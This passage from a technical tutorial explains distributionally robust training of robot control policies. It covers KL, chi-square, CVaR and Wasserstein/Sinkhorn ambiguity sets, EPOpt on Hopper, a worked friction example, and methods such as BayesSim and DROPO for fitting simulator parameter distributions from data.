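$$D_{\chi^2}(q,p_0)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{p_0}\left[\left(\frac{q(\xi)}{p_0(\xi)}-1\right)^2\right]$$

The change in average return from p₀ to q is the p₀-average of (q/p₀ − 1) times J's deviation from its mean. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this change cannot be lower than −√(2r·Var(J)). The bound is attained when the density ratio falls in a straight line as J rises:

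$$\frac{q(\xi)}{p_0(\xi)}=1-\sqrt{\frac{2r}{\mathrm{Var}_{p_0}(J)}}\;\big(J(\xi)-\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[J]\big)$$

This works as long as no ratio is negative. For the fast controller, that holds up to r = 1.44, where the probability of friction 1.0 reaches zero. A radius copied from another paper may need rescaling because definitions differ. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) includes the factor ½, but Kuhn and colleagues omit it, which changes the break-even radius from 0.142 to 0.284.

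*Central Limit Theorem for Two-Time-Scale Approximate Distributionally Robust RL* (2026) uses the formula's first-order term as a correction during training, for small radii. At larger radii, the penalty on variance can lead to absurd choices, because unusually good returns raise the variance just as bad ones do. Tamar, Chow and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures*, show this with a program that learns to choose among three investments. One has a normally distributed return with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. Another always returns more than 1 and has a mean of 3, but occasional enormous gains make its variance infinite. A policy trained on the mean minus the standard deviation settled on the first investment, even though the second has a better chance of exceeding any given return. This can't happen with the true robust value when one policy is at least as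 good as another at every ξ, because the first policy's average is then at least as high under every q.

### CVaR: a cap on the density ratio

CVaR, the conditional value at risk, is the average return over the worst α fraction of cases. It is also a robust value. The ambiguity set consists of all distributions that nowhere multiply the nominal density by more than 1/α:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(J)=\min_{q}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_q[J]\;:\;\frac{q(\xi)}{p_0(\xi)}\le\frac1\alpha\ \text{ for all }\xi\Big\}$$

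The average return is lowest when the worst values of ξ get as much probability as the cap allows, which is 1/α times their nominal probability, and the rest get none. Because the new probabilities must add up to one, these worst values have a total nominal probability of α, counting only part of any value that straddles the boundary. The resulting distribution is p₀ restricted to its worst α fraction and rescaled by 1/α. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also describes CVaR as an expectation under a perturbed distribution.

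Here too a program needs to find only one number:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(J)=\max_t\Big\{t-\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{p_0}\big[\max(t-J(\xi),0)\big]\Big\}$$

The best t is the return that separates the worst α fraction from the rest.

In the friction example, the two controllers have the same CVaR at α = 0.525. The worst 52.5% of floors includes all those with friction 0.4 (10% of the total) and 0.7 (30%), and the remaining 12.5% have friction 1.0. The fast controller's average return over them is (0.1·20 + 0.3·80 + 0.125·100)/0.525 = 73.3. At α = 0.1 only the floors with friction 0.4 remain, so CVaR equals the minimax value.

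The break-even points of the different sets, with the worst distribution at each, are as follows.

| Set | Break-even | Friction 0.4 | Friction 0.7 | Friction 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.158 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| KL(q‖p₀) | 0.110 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| KL(p₀‖q), listed frictions only | 0.088 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| Chi-square, with the factor ½ | 0.142 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
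| CVaR | α = 0.525 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.24 |

Unlike KL and chi-square, CVaR multiplies the probabilities of friction 0.4 and 0.7 by the same factor, although the fast controller returns 20 on one and 80 on the other. KL's weights increase as returns get worse, which makes KL more sensitive than CVaR to rare disasters and to errors in estimating them.

The KL ball of radius r = log(1/α) contains every distribution that obeys the cap, since an average of log(q/p₀) cannot exceed its maximum. It also contains many other distributions, so this formula does not convert a CVaR level into an equivalent KL radius. For α = 0.525, r = 0.64, and the fast controller has a KL robust value of only 52, against a CVaR of 73.3.

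### Training with reweighted parameters

A training program cannot evaluate J at every ξ, so it works with samples. One update with a KL ball goes as follows.

1. Draw N parameter values ξ₁, …, ξ_N from p₀.
2. Run the current policy for K episodes at each value, and average the returns to get an estimate of each J(ξᵢ).
3. Find the β for which the weights $w_i\propto e^{-\hat J_i/\beta}$, scaled to add up to one, have a KL divergence of r from equal weights. Here $\hat J_i$ is the estimate from step 2.
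4. Estimate the ordinary policy gradient at each ξᵢ, which is the direction of change in the network's weights that most increases the return there.
5. Average these gradients with the weights wᵢ and take a small step in that direction.

For CVaR, step 3 sorts the returns and gives equal weight to the lowest αN and none to the rest. For the chi-square ball, the weights fall linearly as the estimated return rises, until they reach zero.

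Step 5 can treat the weights as constants, even though they depend on the policy, because they already minimize the average return. Near a minimum, a small change in the weights has no first-order effect on that average, so the gradient of the robust value equals the gradient under the current worst distribution. Tamar and colleagues prove a general theorem of this kind, which also covers cases where the policy changes the probabilities of the outcomes. They show that, under mild conditions, the sampled gradient converges to the true one as the number of samples grows.

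The most obvious difficulty with a finite number of samples is that reweighting wastes some of them. N samples with unequal weights carry about as much information as 1/Σwᵢ² samples with equal weights. In the friction example, 100 sampled floors are equivalent to about 77 at the break-even KL radius and 21 at r = 1. CVaR with α = 0.1 keeps 10 of every 100. This makes the gradient noisier, and most of the simulation time is spent finding out which parameter values are hard.

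In *Fast and Robust*, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe the need to run many simulators as the bottleneck of such methods. They use a learned model to predict which simulators will be difficult, so the program can choose among many candidates without running them all.

A finite batch also makes the policy look more robust than it is, since the worst distribution can only reweight values in the batch. In a batch of ten floors, there is a 35% chance that none is slippery. The fast controller is then better on every floor in the batch, so the careful one scores worse at any radius. Levy and colleagues show that for CVaR this bias is at most proportional to 1/√(αn) for a batch of n, so the bound depends on the number of samples in the worst α fraction. In their experiments, which trained linear image classifiers, the error was negligible with batches as small as ten, but a rare friction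 that causes a fall is a harder case than most images.

### Bad parameters and bad luck

Noise in the estimated returns biases the result in the opposite direction. Suppose all floors have the same friction and a controller's return varies only because of its starting pose. With one episode per floor, step 3 gives more weight to the lower returns, so the computed robust value falls below the average even though the parameters have no effect.

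The variance of single-episode returns is the variance of J across parameters plus the average variance of returns with the parameters held fixed. Reweighting single trajectories penalizes both, because it puts the ball around the joint distribution of the parameters and the randomness within the episode. The worst case can then put more weight on unlucky starting poses as well as slippery floors.

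This can change which policy ranks higher. If random variation with a standard deviation of 10 is added to both controllers' returns, the break-even radius rises from 0.14 to 0.23 by the variance approximation, because the noise increases the careful controller's small spread by a larger proportion. Averaging ten episodes per floor brings the radius back to 0.15 but takes ten times as many episodes. With a fixed number of episodes, running more on each floor means sampling fewer floors, which raises the risk of missing rare ones. The optimistic bias from small batches and the pessimistic bias from noise may not cancel.

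If the same episodes determine both the weights and the gradient, an episode that went badly by chance gets a large weight in the gradient, which pushes the policy to correct for bad luck. Using separate episodes for the weights and the gradient avoids this.

Some engineers will want the joint objective, because anyone with one expensive robot cares about a fall whether friction or chance causes it. But the radius then covers chance as well as uncertainty about the simulator parameters, so it would be a mistake to set it from measurements of friction.

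### EPOpt

The best-known early algorithm of this type for neural-network policies is EPOpt (Ensemble Policy Optimization), which Rajeswaran and colleagues published in 2017. Its stated objective is the CVaR of J(π, ξ) over the simulator parameters, using ε for the fraction α. The algorithm approximates that objective by ranking single trajectories.

Each iteration draws 240 parameter vectors and runs one episode of up to 1000 steps with each. It keeps only the trajectories whose returns are in the lowest ε fraction, which is 24 trajectories at ε = 0.1. TRPO (trust region policy optimization), a standard algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in each update, then trains the network on those trajectories.

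Rajeswaran and colleagues tested it on Hopper and on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that also moves in a vertical plane. They drew four parameters from normal distributions truncated at fixed limits. The table gives each parameter's mean and standard deviation, with the limits in brackets.

| Parameter | Hopper | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | 6.0 ± 1.5 (3–9) | 6.0 ± 1.5 (3–9) |
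| Ground friction | 2.0 ± 0.25 (1.5–2.5) | 0.5 ± 0.1 (0.3–0.7) |
| Joint damping | 2.5 ± 1.0 (1–4) | 1.5 ± 0.5 (0.5–2.5) |
| Armature | 1.0 ± 0.25 (0.5–1.5) | 0.125 ± 0.04 (0.05–0.2) |

Training on the worst trajectories from the start was unstable. Rajeswaran and colleagues attribute this to poor exploration, since an update computed only from bad trajectories mostly teaches the policy what to avoid. They therefore ran the first 100 iterations with all trajectories (ε = 1) and only the last 100 with the chosen ε.

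The other detail was a baseline, a reference return that the algorithm subtracts from each trajectory's return. In ordinary training a baseline only reduces noise, but with single-trajectory CVaR, omitting it gives the wrong gradient, because changing the policy also changes which trajectories fall into the worst fraction. Tamar and colleagues' formula accounts for this by subtracting the threshold return. EPOpt's baseline was a simple estimate fitted to the selected trajectories. Without a baseline, its performance dropped very quickly once ε fell below 1.

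The two Hopper policies whose means and tenth percentiles appeared earlier had ε = 1 and ε = 0.1. The table adds three other settings, tested on the same grid.

| ε | Mean return | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | 25th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3224 | 1198 | 1354 | 1928 | 3461 |
| 0.5 | 3122 | 984 | 1196 | 1969 | 3430 |
| 0.2 | 3097 | 1527 | 1833 | 3259 | 3362 |
| 0.1 | 3063 | 1618 | 2848 | 3223 | 3286 |
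| 0.05 | 2889 | 1662 | 2633 | 2841 | 2939 |

A policy trained only at the mean parameters had a mean return of 1710 and a tenth percentile of 414, so plain randomization accounts for most of the gain in the mean. Lowering ε then reduces the median somewhat but improves the lower tail, though unevenly. At ε = 0.5 the fifth and tenth percentiles are worse than with no selection, perhaps because of variation between training runs. Going from ε = 0.1 to 0.05 lowers the mean return by 174 points and also lowers the tenth percentile. Noisy gradients are a likely cause, since only twelve trajectories per iteration remain at ε = 0.05. Even the policy trained at ε = 0.1 returned 1618 or less in one test out of twenty.

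Ranking single trajectories probably did little harm on this task. With the simulator parameters fixed, the finished ε = 0.1 policy's tenth-percentile return over starting conditions was nearly the same as its mean return, so luck within an episode hardly mattered. Luck may have mattered more during training, when the policy also added random noise to its actions. Rajeswaran and colleagues found that the ε = 0.1 policy also performed well across the range of models on HalfCheetah. All these tests were in simulation.

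They also trained a Hopper policy with the torso mass fixed at 6 and only friction, damping and armature varying. No reweighting of that p₀ can produce a mass of 5 or 7, so the CVaR objective gave no protection against those masses. The policy still worked across a broad range of masses, though a narrower one than when mass also varied in training. Presumably a gait that tolerates changes in friction and damping also tolerates some change in mass.

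## Balls that move parameters to new values: the Wasserstein distance

Reweighting p₀ can make bad parameter values more likely but cannot add values that p₀ leaves out. An engineer who measured a friction of 0.70 may want protection against 0.65 even if p₀ contains only 0.70. A Wasserstein ball gives that protection because the Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another.

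A transport plan Γ specifies how much probability goes from each nominal value ξ to each new value ξ′. The amounts leaving ξ add up to p₀(ξ), and the amounts arriving at ξ′ add up to q(ξ′). The ground metric d(ξ, ξ′) is the distance between two parameter values. The Wasserstein distance of order p is the cost of the cheapest plan:

$$W_p(q,p_0)=\Big(\min_{\Gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{(\xi,\xi')\sim\Gamma}\big[d(\xi,\xi')^p\big]\Big)^{1/p}$$

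With finitely many values, finding this plan is the transportation problem of linear programming, like shipping goods from warehouses to shops at the lowest cost. If the distance between any two different values is set to 1, the order-1 Wasserstein distance equals total variation. With ordinary distances, a distribution that puts all its probability on a friction of 0.70 is 0.01 away from one that puts it all on 0.69, while the KL divergence between the two is infinite.

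Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, illustrate the difference between KL divergence and Wasserstein distance with a photograph. A poor camera has reduced its contrast, which shifts every grey level a little. The KL divergence between the grey levels of the true image and the recorded one is 5.05, but it is only 2.33 between those of the recorded image and a version so dark that most details disappear. Any KL ball around the recorded image that includes the true image also includes the dark one. The Wasserstein distances are 30.7 for the true image and 84.0 for the dark one, so the true image is closer, as it should be. A friction sensor with a constant offset makes the same kind of error as the camera. If the doubt is about proportions, such as what fraction of floors are wet, reweighting is the more natural choice.

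### One search for each nominal value

To derive the dual, take any q within radius ρ, its cheapest plan Γ, and a penalty λ ≥ 0. The average moving cost is at most $\rho^p$, so

$$\mathbb{E}_q[J]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{\Gamma}\big[J(\xi')+\lambda\,d(\xi,\xi')^p\big]-\lambda\rho^p$$

Sending each ξ to the ξ′ that minimizes the bracket can only lower the right-hand side. Write the result as

$$J_\lambda(\xi)=\min_{\xi'}\big\{J(\xi')+\lambda\,d(\xi,\xi')^p\big\}$$

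Every λ then gives a lower bound on the return under every distribution in the ball, and the robust value is the highest of these bounds:

$$V_\rho(\pi)=\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{p_0}\big[J_\lambda(\xi)\big]-\lambda\rho^p\Big\}$$

Equality holds for much the same reason as for KL. Lowering λ reduces the penalty on moving probability, so probability moves further. At the λ where the average cost reaches $\rho^p$, the moved distribution lies in the ball and attains the bound. Sometimes the average cost jumps past $\rho^p$ because a nominal value has two equally good destinations. Splitting that value's probability between them then makes the average cost equal $\rho^p$. Gao and Kleywegt show that if p₀ consists of N equally weighted samples and a worst distribution exists, some worst distribution splits at most one sample. The best λ is the dual variable, measured here per unit of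 $\rho^p$.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization over Wasserstein Balls with i.i.d. Structure* (2025) describes the benefit as reducing infinitely many dimensions to one number, provided that one can compute the average of $J_\lambda$. This condition is demanding for a simulator, because a Wasserstein ball requires searching the parameter space around every sample rather than just evaluating J at the samples, as with a KL ball. Each step of the search requires more episodes.

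*Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wang, Gao and Xie, 2021) lists the cases in which this search was known to be tractable. Most require the loss function to have a special form, which is unlikely when a neural network controls a simulated robot. A finite grid of parameter values works for any loss, but even ten values for each of Hopper's eleven parameters make a hundred billion points.

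### Conditions on the return

Gao and Kleywegt prove that the dual holds when the return J is lower semicontinuous, meaning that wherever J jumps, it takes the lower value. The 2025 version drops this condition and requires only a positive radius and a finite average return under p₀.

The return must also not fall too fast as parameters move far from their original values. If it falls with the square of the distance and parameters are unbounded, an order-1 ball of any positive radius has a robust value of minus infinity, because moving a tiny probability very far can lower the expected return without limit. An order-2 ball gives a finite value. As with KL, the robust value is always finite when episodes are finite and rewards are bounded.

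For order 1 there is a simple bound. Suppose J changes by at most L per unit of distance, so that L is a Lipschitz constant of J. At λ = L no move lowers the return by more than it costs, so $J_\lambda$ equals J, and the dual gives

$$V_\rho(\pi)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[J]-L\rho$$

The same bound holds for higher orders, whose balls are smaller at the same radius. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) notes that a particular function may not attain the bound. The steepest region of parameter space, such as the frictions at which a robot starts to fall, determines L even if little probability can reach that region within the radius.

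### The two controllers as a transport problem

In the friction example, p₀ assigns probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 to frictions 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0. The ground metric is the difference in friction. The table shows how much each move lowers the fast controller's return, which is 20, 80 and 100 at the three frictions.

| Move | Distance | Return lost | Loss per unit of radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 to 0.4 | 0.3 | 60 | 200 |
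| 1.0 to 0.4 | 0.6 | 80 | 133 |
| 1.0 to 0.7 | 0.3 | 20 | 67 |

The most damaging use of a small radius is to move probability from 0.7 to 0.4. The careful controller loses a quarter as much, so

$$V_\rho(\text{fast})=86-200\rho,\qquad V_\rho(\text{careful})=76.5-50\rho\qquad(\rho\le 0.09)$$

The break-even radius is 9.5/150, or about 0.063. At that radius, the worst mix of floors has 31% at friction 0.4, 9% at 0.7 and 60% at 1.0. The KL ball's worst mix was 26%, 30% and 44%. Total variation and KL take probability from the best floors, but at this radius those floors are too far from the slippery ones to be worth using. At ρ = 0.09 no probability remains at 0.7, and beyond that radius it has to come from 1.0, at a loss of 133 per unit of radius.

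Now suppose friction could also be 0.2, where the fast controller returns −60 and the careful one 40. The engineer has never seen such a floor, so p₀ gives it no probability. Moving probability from 0.4 to 0.2 costs the fast controller 80 points over a distance of 0.2, or 400 per unit of radius. All the probability at 0.4 moves by the time the radius reaches 0.02, which brings the fast controller down to 78. The next most damaging move is from 0.7 straight to 0.2, at 280 per unit. The fast controller reaches the break-even value of 73.3 at

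$$\rho=0.02+\frac{78-73.33}{280}\approx 0.037$$

The worst mix then has 13% of floors at friction 0.2, none at 0.4, 27% at 0.7 and 60% at 1.0. Allowing one unseen value cuts the break-even radius by more than 40%. With a KL(q‖p₀) ball, which excludes the new friction, the break-even radius stays at 0.11.

This sensitivity to unseen values is the main reason to use a Wasserstein ball, but it makes the robust value depend on simulated returns that the engineer may never have checked. If the simulator produces inaccurate returns at friction 0.2, the robust value will be inaccurate too.

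### Choosing the ground metric

If friction is the only uncertain parameter, the difference in friction is an obvious ground metric. If there are others, such as load, the modeller has to decide what difference in load, in kilograms, counts as the same distance as a given difference in friction. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) calls the ground cost "a modelling choice, not a numerical detail".

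The choice of ground metric can determine which policy has the higher robust value. Suppose p₀ puts all its probability on the best guess, a friction of 0.7 and a load of 10 kg, where controllers A and B both return 90. A loses 100 points per unit decrease in friction and 2 per extra kilogram, while B loses 40 and 10. If the ground metric adds the change in friction to the change in load, each controller's order-1 robust value is 90 minus the radius times the larger of its two loss rates.

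| Units in the ground metric | Steepest loss, A | Steepest loss, B | Better controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction and kilograms | 100 (friction) | 40 (friction) | B |
| Friction and tonnes | 2000 (load) | 10,000 (load) | A |
| Standard errors: 0.05 and 2 kg | 5 (friction) | 20 (load) | A |

The first two rows describe the same robot, with the load measured in different units. In kilograms, a change in load counts as a much larger distance than a change in friction, so the worst distribution changes only friction. If the load is measured in tonnes instead, the worst distribution changes only the load. A KL ball doesn't depend on the choice of units.

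The last row divides each difference by its measurement error. This is a good default because a radius of 1 then means an average displacement of one standard error. Zhu and colleagues also recommend normalizing quantities with different units before combining them. Dividing by the width of a hand-picked range removes the units too, but it makes the metric as arbitrary as the range.

Errors in different parameters are often correlated. Someone who drags a crate across a floor and measures the force learns the product of mass and friction better than either factor. A mass that is too high then usually comes with a friction that is too low. The Mahalanobis distance takes account of this:

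$$d(\xi,\xi')=\sqrt{(\xi-\xi')^{\top}\Lambda\,(\xi-\xi')}$$

Here Λ can be the inverse of the covariance matrix of the measurement errors. Suppose the errors in mass and friction have a correlation of −0.9. Raising the mass by one standard error and lowering the friction by one then has length 1.03, while raising both by one standard error has length 4.47. Without the correlation, both moves would have length 1.41. *Data-driven Optimal Cost Selection for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2017) instead learns Λ from examples, so that pairs that belong together are close and other pairs stay apart.

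Some combinations of parameter values are physically impossible. For example, none of a rigid body's three principal moments of inertia can exceed the sum of the other two, and changing one alone can break this rule. The simplest remedy is to give forbidden moves an infinite transport cost. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) does this in image classification, so that the pixels can change but the label can't. In a simulator, the same method keeps well-measured parameters fixed.

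Two robotics methods measure distance in spaces other than the parameter space. According to Zhu and colleagues, Abdullah and colleagues compare distributions of the robot's next state, so units must be chosen for states instead of parameters. Ren and Majumdar (2021), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning via Adversarial Environment Generation*, learn a metric in which nearby environments have similar costs for the current policy. This metric reflects how much a change matters for the task, not how plausible the change is.

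### Orders 1, 2 and infinity

*Sensitivity analysis of Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization problems* (2020) describes the ball as a set of random displacements, each added to ξ drawn from p₀. For order 1, the average length of the displacement may not exceed ρ. For order 2, its root-mean-square length may not exceed ρ, so long displacements count more heavily. For order infinity, no displacement may be longer than ρ.

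The infinite order has a particularly simple robust value, which Kuhn and colleagues derive:

$$V_\rho(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p_0}\Big[\min_{d(\xi,\xi')\le\rho}J(\xi')\Big]$$

This is ordinary minimax over a neighbourhood of each nominal value, averaged over p₀. If p₀ is a single best guess, it is minimax training on a ball around that guess.

To compare the orders on the two controllers, we let friction take any value from 0.2 to 1.0 and interpolate the returns linearly between the listed ones.

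| Order | Break-even radius | Worst distribution at break-even |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.037 | 13% of floors at friction 0.2, the rest unchanged at 0.7 or 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.072 | 0.4 falls to 0.23, 0.7 to 0.62, and 1.0 to 0.97 |
| Infinity | 0.090 | Every friction falls by 0.09 |

The order-1 distribution concentrates the loss on a few floors. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) gives an extreme example. Suppose p₀ puts all its probability at zero, and the return falls by 1 for every unit by which ξ exceeds 1. With ρ = 0.1 and order 1, moving 1% of the probability to 10 lowers the expected return by 0.09, and moving 0.1% to 100 lowers it by 0.099. The loss approaches 0.1 but never reaches it as a smaller share moves farther, so no worst distribution exists. At order 2, the largest loss is only 0.0025, from moving 0.25% of the probability to 2. At order infinity there is no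 loss, because no probability can move farther than 0.1.

Order 1 therefore makes sense when a few measurements may be badly wrong, though its result can depend heavily on the limits of the parameter range. Order infinity fits a guaranteed manufacturing tolerance, where every part lies within a known distance of its specification. Order 2 is reasonable for ordinary measurement noise and is the easiest to optimize with gradients.

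### A penalty instead of a radius

Sinha and colleagues avoid the search for the right λ by fixing it in advance. In terms of simulator parameters, their objective is

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p_0}\Big[\min_{\xi'}\big\{J(\pi,\xi')+\lambda\,d(\xi,\xi')^2\big\}\Big]$$

One update draws ξ from p₀, moves it to lower the expression in braces and find a bad ξ′ nearby, and then improves the policy at ξ′. The radius results from the calculation, as the square root of the average squared distance of the moves.

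A large λ makes the inner problem easy if J is smooth in ξ. Let H be the most that the slope of J can change per unit of distance. The slope of the penalty increases by 2λ per unit of distance, so when 2λ exceeds H, the sum of J and the penalty curves upwards everywhere. It then has a single minimum, and gradient descent converges to it quickly. Suppose that for friction, H is 1000, the slope of J at the nominal value is 200, and λ is 1000. The minimum is then at most 200/(2000 − 1000) = 0.2 from the nominal value.

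The method is easy only for small moves. At small λ the function being minimized may have several local minima, and gradient descent may stop in the wrong one. Sinha and colleagues show that finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard for networks with ReLU units, which are not smooth. Contacts and falls can similarly make a simulated robot's return change abruptly. The method also requires the return to be differentiable in ξ. Ren and Majumdar's simulation was not differentiable, so they replaced the return with a learned predictor.

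The penalty form comes with a certificate. By the dual, any λ gives a guarantee at every radius, including radii that training never used:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[J]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[J_\lambda]-\lambda\rho^p\quad\text{for every } q \text{ with } W_p(q,p_0)\le\rho$$

For the fast controller with friction 0.2 included, order 1 and λ = 300, only the floors at 0.4 move. The average of $J_\lambda$ is 84, so the certificate is 84 − 300ρ. At ρ = 0.02, the radius the moves use, the certificate is 78, which equals the true robust value. At ρ = 0.05 it is 69, compared with a true value of 69.6, and at ρ = 0.3 it is −6, compared with 10.

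Like the robust value, the certificate covers only an average return. It also requires finding the true minimum in $J_\lambda$. If the search stops too early, the computed $J_\lambda$ and the guarantee are both too high.

When n samples are used in place of p₀, the guarantee holds with high probability after subtracting an error that shrinks like 1/√n and grows with the complexity of the network. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that this error may make the bound too loose for security-critical uses, and they left it out of their plots. Someone who specified p₀ by hand can reduce the error by drawing as many samples as the simulator budget allows, but this doesn't show that the real distribution lies within ρ of p₀.

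Their experiments on handwritten digits support the method for small perturbations. The inner problem had the right shape for 98% of the training images, and the classifier resisted attacks at least as well as the alternatives. For large perturbations, the method did worse than the alternatives. Training took five to ten times as long as usual.

A fixed λ also tests policies at different radii, which is a drawback when choosing between them. At λ = 230 in the order-1 friction example, all floors at 0.4 and 0.7 move to 0.2 for the fast controller, an average displacement of 0.17. No floors move for the careful controller, because no move lowers its return by more than 100 per unit of distance. An engineer who wants a fixed radius has to adjust λ as the policy changes, raising it when the average move is too long.

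Wen and Yang (2026) argue in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling* that Wasserstein problems are hard to solve exactly, and that relaxed versions admit many distributions inconsistent with p₀, which makes decisions overly cautious. The first objection is fair for most simulators. The second depends on the ground metric, since a poor metric would admit such distributions and cause the same excess caution even if the problem were solved exactly.

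### Sinkhorn balls

Another way to make the inner problem easier is to replace the search for the single worst ξ′ with sampling. The Sinkhorn distance adds an entropy term to the transport cost, which penalizes plans that send all the probability from one value to one destination. Wang, Gao and Xie derive the dual for a ball defined by this distance. With moving cost c and smoothing strength ε, the minimum $J_\lambda(\xi)$ becomes

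$$-\lambda\varepsilon\,\log\mathbb{E}_{\xi'\sim k_\xi}\big[e^{-J(\xi')/(\lambda\varepsilon)}\big]$$

where $k_\xi$ is a distribution around ξ with density proportional to $e^{-c(\xi,\xi')/\varepsilon}$. For a squared distance and unbounded parameters, $k_\xi$ is a bell curve centred on ξ. A program can draw several values from it, run the policy at each, and give more weight to the bad ones. It needs no gradient of the simulator. The weights have the same exponential form as in a KL ball, but they apply separately around each nominal value, so probability cannot jump between distant values without cost.

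Suppose two sampled frictions give returns of −60 and 20. With λε = 10, the worse one gets 99.97% of the weight, so the result is close to a hard minimum. With λε = 80, it gets 73%. Zhu and colleagues advise choosing ε on the scale of typical moving costs, because the ground metric has little effect if ε is too large, and computation becomes slow and unstable if it is too small.

The smoothing also changes the centre of the ball. As λ grows, the expression above approaches the plain average of J over $k_\xi$. Training against the smallest possible Sinkhorn ball is therefore domain randomization with p₀ smoothed by $k_\xi$, so an engineer should judge the smoothed distribution, not p₀, as the starting point.

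When p₀ is a set of samples, the worst distribution in an ordinary Wasserstein ball is typically a set of isolated points, as in the friction example. A Sinkhorn ball can give a continuous distribution, which is more believable for a quantity like friction. Wang (2025), in *Iterative Sampling Methods for Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization*, computes this distribution along with the decision and suggests using it to generate stress tests. For a simulator, an engineer could look at the sampled frictions and masses and reject an unrealistic ball before trusting the policy.

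Existing work in control mostly places Sinkhorn balls around distributions other than that of the simulator parameters ξ. *Distributionally Robust Deep Q-Learning* (2025) places them around the distribution of the next state. Cescon, Martin and Ferrari-Trecate (2026), in *Sinkhorn Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Control*, place one around the distribution of the noise acting on a linear system, and show that the best linear controller can be found by solving a convex problem, even with safety constraints. They recommend the approach when only a few noise samples are available, because a reference distribution can supply prior knowledge. Engineers who have measured only a few robots have similarly little data about ξ, but optimizing a neural-network policy is not a convex problem, which makes it harder than the linear case.

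## Setting the centre and radius from measurements

Every ball needs a radius and a nominal distribution p₀ at its centre. Measurements can help set both, but the choices they justify depend on whether the parameters ξ vary across a population of robots or sites, or are fixed, unknown properties of one robot.

### Where the nominal distribution comes from

Hand-picked ranges need no data from the robot. Muratore and colleagues report that fixed distributions have in several cases worked on real robots, but usually perform worse than distributions that adapt to real data. Most methods also treat the parameters as independent, so they miss correlated errors, such as those in mass and friction estimates from a drag test.

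System identification searches for the ξ at which the simulator best reproduces recordings of the robot. The result is a single value, which can be used as the mean of a normal distribution, with the covariance of the estimation error as its covariance.

*BayesSim* (Ramos, Possas and Fox, 2019) instead estimates a full posterior, the probabilities of the possible ξ given the recordings. It draws many values of ξ from a broad prior, runs the simulator at each, and reduces every trajectory to a few statistics, such as the mean and variance of the changes in state. It then trains a model to predict a distribution of ξ from these statistics. Given the statistics of the real recordings, the model returns the posterior. The method does not need access to the simulator's equations. In a test with a pole balanced on a cart, the posterior favoured both a long, light pole and a short, heavy one, because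 either explained the motion.

In these tests, all run in simulation, the benefit of a narrower p₀ depended on the task. When an arm could keep pushing an object and correct its course, training on friction drawn uniformly from 0.1 to 1.0 worked well. When the arm had to hit a puck once and let it slide, the uniform prior did very badly, and the posterior gave much better results near the true friction.

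A third approach fits p₀ directly to logged robot data. Tiboni, Arndt and Kyrki (2022), in *DROPO*, choose the mean μ and covariance Σ of a normal distribution to make the logged transitions as likely as possible:

$$\max_{\mu,\Sigma}\;\sum_t\log\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mathcal N(\mu,\Sigma)}\big[P_\xi(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\big]$$

Here $P_\xi$ is the simulator's probability density for the next state. For each logged transition, the program puts the simulator in the recorded state, applies the recorded action under many sampled ξ, and fits a Gaussian to the resulting next states. It then adjusts μ and the variances so that the states the robot actually reached become more likely. The log can come from any safe policy or from a person guiding the arm by hand, but it has to contain informative motion. For example, an object's friction can't be learned unless the object moves.

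The method has one setting that needs careful tuning, an allowance for sensor noise. If the allowance is too small, noise inflates the estimated spread in ξ, and if it is too large, the estimate leaves out real spread. Tiboni and colleagues raise it until the simulator's prediction error stops falling noticeably.

Minimizing squared prediction error would not work for fitting a distribution over ξ, because the optimum is always a single value. The expected error under any distribution is an average of the errors at single values, so it can never be lower than the error at the best one. DROID, an earlier method that uses squared error, collapsed to a single value in every test that Tiboni and colleagues ran.

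### How accurate a fitted distribution is

In one simulated test, an arm pushed a box whose properties changed after every run, so the true distribution of those properties was known. DROPO learned from 50 short runs. The last column below gives the radius that a KL(q‖p₀) ball around the fitted distribution would need to contain the true one, treating all the distributions as normal.

| Parameter | True mean and s.d. | Fitted mean and s.d. | KL radius needed |
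|---|---|---|---|
| Box mass | 0.70 ± 0.30 | 0.79 ± 0.11 | 2.7 |
| Friction, pushing direction | 0.80 ± 0.20 | 0.68 ± 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Friction, sideways | 0.80 ± 0.20 | 0.60 ± 0.03 | 34 |

The fitted sideways friction is so far off because the runs mostly pushed the box straight ahead. DROPO actually truncates its distributions at two standard deviations, which makes the required radii infinite. Yet policies trained on the fitted distribution did almost as well as policies trained on the true one. The divergence includes the full error in sideways friction even if that error hardly affects the return, so a radius large enough to contain the true distribution can be far larger than the task requires.

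A KL ball also needs a larger radius to contain the true distribution when its centre is too narrow than when its centre is too wide. Swapping the fitted and true distributions of box mass would reduce the required radius from 2.7 to 0.63. An engineer using a KL ball should therefore prefer a p₀ that is somewhat too wide.

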